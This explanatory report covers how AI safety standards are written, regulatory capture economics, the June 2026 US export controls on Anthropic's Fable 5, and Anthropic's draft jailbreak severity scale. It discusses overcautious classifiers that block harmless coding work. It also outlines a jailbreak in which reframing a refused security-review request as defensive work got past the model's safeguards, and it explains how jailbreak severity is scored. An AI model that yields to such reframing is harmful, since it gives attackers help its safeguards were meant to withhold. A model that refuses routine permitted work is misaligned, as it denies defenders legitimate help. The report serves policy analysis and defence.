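# Who writes AI safety standards when developers and governments share the work

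## Safety standards, severity ratings and how their authors can shape them

AI safety standards are agreed written rules for how to measure the danger an AI model poses, or for what its developer must do about that danger. In 2026 the largest American AI developers and the US government began writing such rules together. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as creating a national self-governing structure. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and noted pushback from some competitors, advocates and governments. Much of the argument is about who should write the rules, because the companies that know most about the models also sell them, and a rule about danger can decide which models reach customers.

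The choices involved often look technical. Log4Shell, for example, is a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published worked examples in which someone tricks a hypothetical model into finding Log4Shell. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, the trick is serious if it works in December 2021, when no other tool can find the flaw, but rates zero if it works today, when every security scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic could have picked a different comparison, such as what a person with no security training could do alone.

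### Terms, actors and the route to binding rules

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse or adding a classifier (a second AI system that blocks dangerous requests). A jailbreak is a technique that gets past safeguards. A severity rating grades how serious a flaw, an incident or a risk is. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Developers publish their own thresholds in documents called frontier AI frameworks.

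A tester who asks a model to break into fifty practice networks, and finds that it gets into thirty, has run an evaluation. Someone must still give that result a severity rating and set the threshold at which the developer has to hold the model back. Both decisions usually rest on a baseline, which is what people can already do without the model or jailbreak being assessed. The capability gain, or uplift, is how much more they can do with it.

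Most of these standards start out voluntary. A legislature can copy one into law. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report that the bill's language mirrors California's AI laws. A customer or cloud company can also make a standard binding by contract, by requiring compliance as a condition of business. A government can also treat a severity judgment as grounds for using powers it already has. The US Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak.

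The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models fall under a federal early-access scheme. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are the established leading developers. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by leading developers, publishes shared safety practices and lists support for standards among its mandates. Think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) draft alternatives. Many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, have little part in the drafting. DeepSeek, in China, is one of the best-known open-weight developers.

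### Six choices that an author makes

Whoever writes a measure of danger must decide which harms count, what baseline to use, where to set the threshold, who scores, who sees the evidence and who can revise the result. Any of these choices can favour one developer, even if nobody falsifies a test.

Politico reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This test would not cover a company whose chatbot helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums, but it might cover a company whose model was better at biology or hacking, even before that model had hurt anyone.

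The baseline can favour a developer if testers apply it unevenly. For example, testers might compare an open-weight model with an ordinary web search, but compare a jailbreak of a closed commercial model with everything people can already download. Even if both models helped a user find the same bug, the open-weight model would show a large capability gain and the closed model would show none.

Thresholds are hard to set even in good faith. One reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), is that what counts as an advanced hacking capability today may become routine defensive practice later. Some laws base the threshold on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to measure. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that companies tried to have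 that threshold raised during the drafting of the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A developer whose model fell just below the raised threshold would avoid duties that a rival just above it had to meet.

Developers have a reason to underrate flaws in their own models and to overrate flaws in their competitors' models. Both incentives were present to some degree in the Fable 5 dispute. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic described the problem as a potential narrow jailbreak, while officials received reports about work by researchers at Amazon, which also develops AI models, and at several other companies.

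Access to the evidence matters commercially as well as scientifically. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the NSA designates through classified benchmarking. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, reports that officials circulated the implementing framework privately to a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and will not publish it. Companies with a copy can plan launches around rules that newcomers have to guess.

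Reviewers can also influence ratings by revising scores. Anthropic's draft scale allows them to raise a score above the calculated result but never to lower it below that result. This stops a developer from arguing for a lower rating of its own flaw, but it would also allow a reviewer with a commercial interest to add a level to a rival's flaw and leave its own at the calculated figure. Whoever controls the rules has even more power. Stanger gives the example of Facebook, which set up an Oversight Board for content decisions in 2020. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

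### Regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

Stigler argued that existing firms gain more when the state keeps out new competitors than when it gives them a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. He proposed that every industry with enough political power will therefore seek to control entry. When Stigler wrote, the US airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The number of interstate motor carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, even though the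 amount of freight hauled by truck grew immensely. Stigler argued that voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to make learning about the policy worthwhile, while the industry gains enough to organise and to supply a political party with votes and resources.

One of Stigler's cases comes close to a safety standard. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station and only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, which competed with the railways. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks were less of a threat to railways over long distances) and where the roads were better. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation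 in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The limits reflected both road damage and commercial interest, and a reader of the statute could not have told how much each contributed.

Stigler's general claim is weaker than his most famous sentence suggests. He also tested the theory on the dates when states began to license occupations, and conceded that the results were not robust. A ProMarket essay published fifty years after his article lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The largest firms also don't always gain the most from regulation. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a softer version of the theory, summarised in Conversable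 Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule may do good on balance and still reduce competition. American drug approval is one example, since large firms can bear its costs far more easily than small innovators can.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can profit from an expensive rule even when it has to obey the rule itself. The paper compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A firm that raises its competitors' costs doesn't have to sell at a loss, and it can profit even if the competitors survive, because they produce less and the market price rises. One example in the paper is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

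Their model has one dominant firm, which leads on price, and a fringe of small firms that follow. If the rule leaves demand unchanged, the dominant firm gains when

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly buyers and small producers respond to a change in price. The left-hand side is the price rise if the dominant firm keeps its output steady. With a market share of 80 per cent and both elasticities equal to one, the divisor is six. A standard that adds $6 a unit to the small firms' costs then raises the price by about $1, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that $1.

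A safety evaluation is usually a different sort of expense, because the bill for testing a model is much the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, observe that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, those that grow with output. A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it does not push up prices by the route above. It acts on survival. Salop and Scheffman noted that a large enough rise in average cost makes some small firms leave and deters others from entering. Invented figures show the scale of the effect:

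| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before testing | $1.5 billion | $7.5 million |
| Cost of the required test | $10 million | $10 million |
| Test as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit after testing | $1.49 billion | loss of $2.5 million |

If the small developer closes and the large one picks up half of its sales, at a profit of 50 cents on each extra dollar, the large developer gains $12.5 million a year, which is more than the price of the test.

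A test that every independent expert considered essential would create the same unequal burden, so the burden does not prove capture. A government can also reduce it by charging according to revenue or by testing at public expense. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely in recent decades to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors, and that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, might also try to sway a central regulator. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, is more suspicious. It argues that sincere campaigners can persuade lawmakers to focus mainly on a new technology's harms, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the resulting rules to their advantage.

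### Early evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to look for capture in American AI policy. They counted something as capture only if industry influence had brought about a policy outcome against the public interest. The interviewees were two people with experience as congressional staff, five academics or researchers, and ten people or groups from civil society, four of them in Europe. At the time, none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

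Agenda-setting, which includes promoting default standards and choosing the metrics for harm, came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and selective control of information in nine. The published abstract by Wei and colleagues also reports that the social or intellectual status of industry figures came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

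Most interviewees nevertheless did not think industry had already captured US policy. The majority feared industry would obtain weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of the three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer said large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they spend little on compliance while competitors have to reach the same level. This is closer to Salop and Scheffman's mechanism.

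The counts show which mechanisms the experts worried about, not how often those mechanisms occurred. The interviewer gave each expert a list of mechanisms and asked which mattered most, and this may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place more than two years before the joint drafting of 2026. A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), sorted tactics into 27 mechanisms, one of them the setting of standards by consortia that leave out other stakeholders, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The paper states that it does not aim to measure how much capture occurs. Its categories also left room for judgment, since before discussion the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

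### The case for writing the rules together

Officials who exclude developers have to write rules for systems they may be unable to examine. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private firms pay more, and adds that some risks may be foreseeable only to people close to the technology's development. Wei and colleagues likewise consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and information about what companies are doing.

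Access to the models is a practical obstacle. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. An evaluator who has only the public product may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but refuses to use it. Computing power is also scarce outside industry. Wei and colleagues describe university researchers who depend on companies because their own institutions cannot run large models.

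Developers also see where a crude rule would do damage. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find software flaws, so a standard that rated all bug-finding as dangerous would leave more software unrepaired. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Rivals in the same drafting group have some reason to resist a rule that favours only one of them, but much less reason to resist one that favours them all over a newcomer.

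The expertise gap can change, however. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to find a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. Industry's advice is also not neutral. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes policymakers who recognize how little they know and seek help from dominant technology companies that have their own interests. Von Knebel objects to making private actors the sole arbiters of what regulators know, which is narrower than objecting to consulting them.

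Developers can contribute knowledge without controlling all six choices. They often have the best evidence of what a model can do and what other tools can already do. Engineers have no special authority on how many deaths should count as a catastrophe, because that is not a technical question. CNAS proposes dividing the work so that CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to learn how attacks and defences are changing, and a standing government process would reproduce and rate each reported jailbreak.

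## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of a leading AI model for the first time. Officials and developers had no agreed way to rate the severity of the jailbreak that prompted the restriction. Anthropic considered it minor, while the administration considered it serious. Their settlement committed Anthropic to help write standards for future releases.

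### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the early-access arrangement. Security agencies had 60 days to build the classified tests and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The section on frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one.

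A May draft of the executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked closely with officials as they developed the approach behind the order.

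Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 went on general release. Claude was meant to route requests to Fable 5 for help with hacking or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had told Anthropic they would treat the launch as the order's first test.

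Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, accused the company of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

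Amazon researchers who were testing Fable 5 that week found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

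On Friday officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. At 5:21 pm the company received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters privately notify a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, the government had never before extended export controls to AI models and access to them in this way. Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,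 so by 10 pm it had shut both models down for everyone.

### How serious the jailbreak was

The most detailed public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic shared the paper with her privately and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws, along with new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but accepted the task when the researchers framed it as ordinary defensive work. The researchers also did several further steps by hand.

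Moussouris denied that this was a bypass. People who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that no developer could remove that ability from a model without making it worse at defending software. She knows the government's side too, since she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and she spent years renegotiating international controls on "intrusion software", whose original 2013 wording had accidentally covered defensive work.

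Anthropic based its case on comparison tests. It reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one instance Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anyone can download Kimi K2.7, so no order to Anthropic could keep attackers from using it.

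These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not obtained anything new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. If eight models all produce the same demonstration, the task was too easy to tell them apart, and Fable 5's advantage over a small model such as Haiku 4.5 would show only on harder code. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the Mythos class, but it describes no trial on harder targets. The company also ran the tests on its own product, and its first public account was incomplete. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and omitted the planted flaws and the exploit code.

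Sacks judged the jailbreak by what the safeguards were meant to protect. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his 13 June post. In his account, a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted regulators to treat as a cyberweapon. Sacks thought it was hard to consider such a bypass anything but serious. On this view, it matters little that the first person to bypass the barrier obtained only an ordinary result. Administration officials went further and told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the model's full cyber abilities. Neither Moussouris's description of the paper nor Anthropic's tests support that claim.

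The two sides also disagree about what happened on the phone. Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that executives had been in touch within 15 minutes, received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may describe the same conversations. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports that Amodei argued in three calls that the finding did not amount to a real jailbreak. An official who had already decided that it did could easily have taken this for a refusal.

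Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's paper, so the letter shows what practitioners thought of the general argument but is not a second assessment of the evidence.

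The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. The claim has only one anonymous source, though it fits the earlier worries about the Korean telecoms firm.

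### What settled the matter

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. On 18 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal to restore access to the models and jointly develop a framework for judging when a future jailbreak posed a serious danger.

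Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he allowed an approved list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list at any time and noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

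Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The figure does not measure how well the classifier handles other techniques. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

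Anthropic maintained throughout that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and Anthropic believed Amazon had got only into this margin. The company trained a classifier to close the gap, though it did not consider the gap dangerous. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would hurt defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this one had, and that every American developer was now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar export controls.

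CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown. At a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026), the Commerce Department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the decision, which he attributed to an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He confirmed that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required.

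Along with the new classifier, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
- **Information about jailbreaks.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, share new safeguards for testing and take part in the clearinghouse.
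- **Resources for research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and supply computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard, and contribute tests and tools that the government can use across the industry.

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with officials on standards and protocols covering both its existing models and later ones. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Helping to write standards had therefore become one of the conditions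 for keeping Fable 5 on sale.

### Amazon, Anthropic and the drafting of the scale

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic by the time it reported the flaw. TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* quotes an Amazon announcement from April, in which Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud services. Amazon was also one of the first Glasswing partners and had AI models that competed with Anthropic's. On 30 June Anthropic named Amazon as a partner in drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, the kind of flaw Amazon had just reported.

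Amazon was probably not trying to damage a rival. It went to Anthropic first, Jassy told Bessent that his concern extended to every leading developer, and a long shutdown would have hurt Amazon's own investment. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, though he almost certainly knew how strained relations already were.

The drafters' shared interests are a bigger problem for the scale. Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners. It also sells access to Fable 5 through their cloud services, so all of them stand to lose business when the government forces the model offline. Each also develops models that officials could restrict next. They therefore have good reason to prefer a scale that would give a low rating to a finding like Amazon's.

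The draft serves that interest. Its first criterion is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. Amodei had made much the same argument on 12 June but failed to persuade officials. Amazon's finding would score low on this criterion if Anthropic's comparison tests were used as the evidence. Anthropic thus helped turn its defence in a dispute over its own product into part of the measure for judging future disputes.

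The criterion may still be sensible. Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter reached a similar view without any announced part in the drafting, and removing a model does little to stop attackers who can get the same help elsewhere. But none of the companies Anthropic named had a commercial reason to argue, as Sacks did, that breaking a barrier around a very dangerous ability is serious in itself. The government might have made that argument. Politico had described the government as a joint author of the framework, but when Anthropic announced the scale, it named only companies as drafting partners and mentioned work with the government under the separate commitment to a common standard.

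Anthropic was not entirely free to write what suited it, either. The administration could take its main products off the market again, and the company had just blocked work it considered harmless in order to get them back. A developer in that position might agree to an overcautious standard because officials want one. That could also hurt the public if defenders got less help and attackers used other models.

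### Whether an agreed measure would restrain the government

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". This supports using a severity scale, because if officials had to score a jailbreak on published criteria, CAISI or an outside laboratory could try to reproduce the result, and the developer could contest a specific number. In June Amodei had to argue his case by telephone, and Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

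Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making policy through private letters to single companies instead of general rules. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the controls, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. A common scale would make such suspicions easier to check, because anyone could compare how officials treated two companies with similar flaws. OpenAI was also affected. According to Spencer Fane, it released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request.

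However, companies cannot bind the Commerce Department with a scale they write themselves. Ten days after the executive order ruled out mandatory licensing under its frontier-model section, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement under older export laws. The law firm Spencer Fane found no criteria in Lutnick's final letter for reimposing the controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

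A jailbreak score would also have been irrelevant if the administration's main worry was Chinese access to Mythos, or Anthropic's general willingness to cooperate. Lutnick's later remarks suggest that cooperation mattered a good deal. In an interview on 2 September, some weeks before the White House signed its accord with leading developers, a reporter asked him whether he trusted Amodei. "They've done what we asked," he replied. "They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

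In a commentary for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Elly Rostoum argues that the administration must say who decides when a threat is serious enough, on what quality of evidence and through what process. A severity scale can improve the evidence, but the decision stays with whichever official holds the export powers, unless Congress or a formal regulation gives that official a procedure to follow.

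## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In the first days of July 2026, as Fable 5 returned to general use, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale grades jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4 by how much they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms, which they had failed to do in June. It asked academia, industry, civil society and government to criticize the draft.

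Developers need a way to rank jailbreaks because they cannot expect to prevent them all. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the software security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. People can phrase the same request in endless ways, but any filter has a limited number of rules. Software companies have a similar problem with bugs and use severity ratings to help decide which to fix first.

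### How to calculate a score

A reviewer scores the jailbreak separately on four measures, which Anthropic calls axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could lead to real attacks.

| Axis | What the reviewer asks | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, give the same help | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4 points) |
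| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability (0 points) | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it confidential (0 points) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full points) |

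Capability gain matters most. The reviewer considers whether the jailbreak would help experts as well as beginners, and how good the output is. Suppose a jailbroken model lists a hundred possible flaws in a program, but only three are real and picking them out takes expert skill. The reviewer should score this jailbreak lower than one that produces only the three real flaws, because the attacker gains less from it.

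Ease of weaponization concerns skill with AI models, not skill at hacking. A jailbreak might take days of prompting by someone who knows language models well, but produce work that would help a professional hacker. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. The reviewer assumes that the attacker already has the jailbreak instructions, since discoverability covers how they might get them.

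Breadth is close to what researchers call universality. CNAS (2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. One well-known early jailbreak of ChatGPT worked on almost any restricted question. The CJS scale counts only offensive cyber tasks, so a technique that also got answers about dangerous chemistry would gain no extra points.

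With G, B, W and D standing for the four scores in the order of the table, the calculation has four steps:

1. If G = 0, stop. The jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational".
2. If G is above zero, add the scores: S = G + B + W + D.
3. Convert S into a provisional level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical).
4. Raise the level if the total seems to understate the real danger. Never lower it.

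*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples that Anthropic published from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a website's database, rates CJS-0 because common tutorials teach the same thing.

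Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger, since log(a × b) = log a + log b. A jailbreak three times as useful as another and twice as likely to reach attackers would then be six times as dangerous. But the points are judgments, not measurements of harm, and Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit".

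A sum also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak that gives modest help but is public and works on the first try could get the same total as one that gives expert help but is known only to a single trusted researcher. They call for different responses because the first may already be in use, while the developer may have time to build a careful fix for the second. Officials would therefore need to see the four scores as well as the final level.

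The stop rule limits this trade-off by rating a jailbreak CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero, whatever it scores on the other three axes. Without the rule, a public jailbreak that worked instantly on every task could get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new. Under the rule, such a jailbreak's rating depends on whether the reviewer scores capability gain at zero or slightly above. Based on Anthropic's comparison tests, Amazon's finding would have been CJS-0.

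Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising a level at the final step. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no prospect of fixing the jailbreak. Or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with another unresolved finding. The ban on lowering the level does not prevent a developer from scoring the axes too low earlier. It is unclear whether a reviewer could raise a jailbreak that scored zero for capability gain, because the scoring stops before that step.

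### Log4Shell at different dates

Log4Shell was a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Anthropic's appendix has three entries in which a jailbroken model finds this flaw, two set in December 2021 and one in the present.

In the December 2021 entries, no other tool can find the flaw, so the jailbreak scores above zero for capability gain and the reviewer goes on to the other axes. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, because breadth depends on how many things the jailbreak works on, not how many computers have the flaw. That score would badly understate the danger of a flaw in software used by companies all over the world. A reviewer could correct for this at the last step, since Anthropic's first reason for raising a level fits this case almost exactly.

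The capability gain in the present-day entry is zero, so the reviewer stops at CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the jailbreak were public and worked on the first try.

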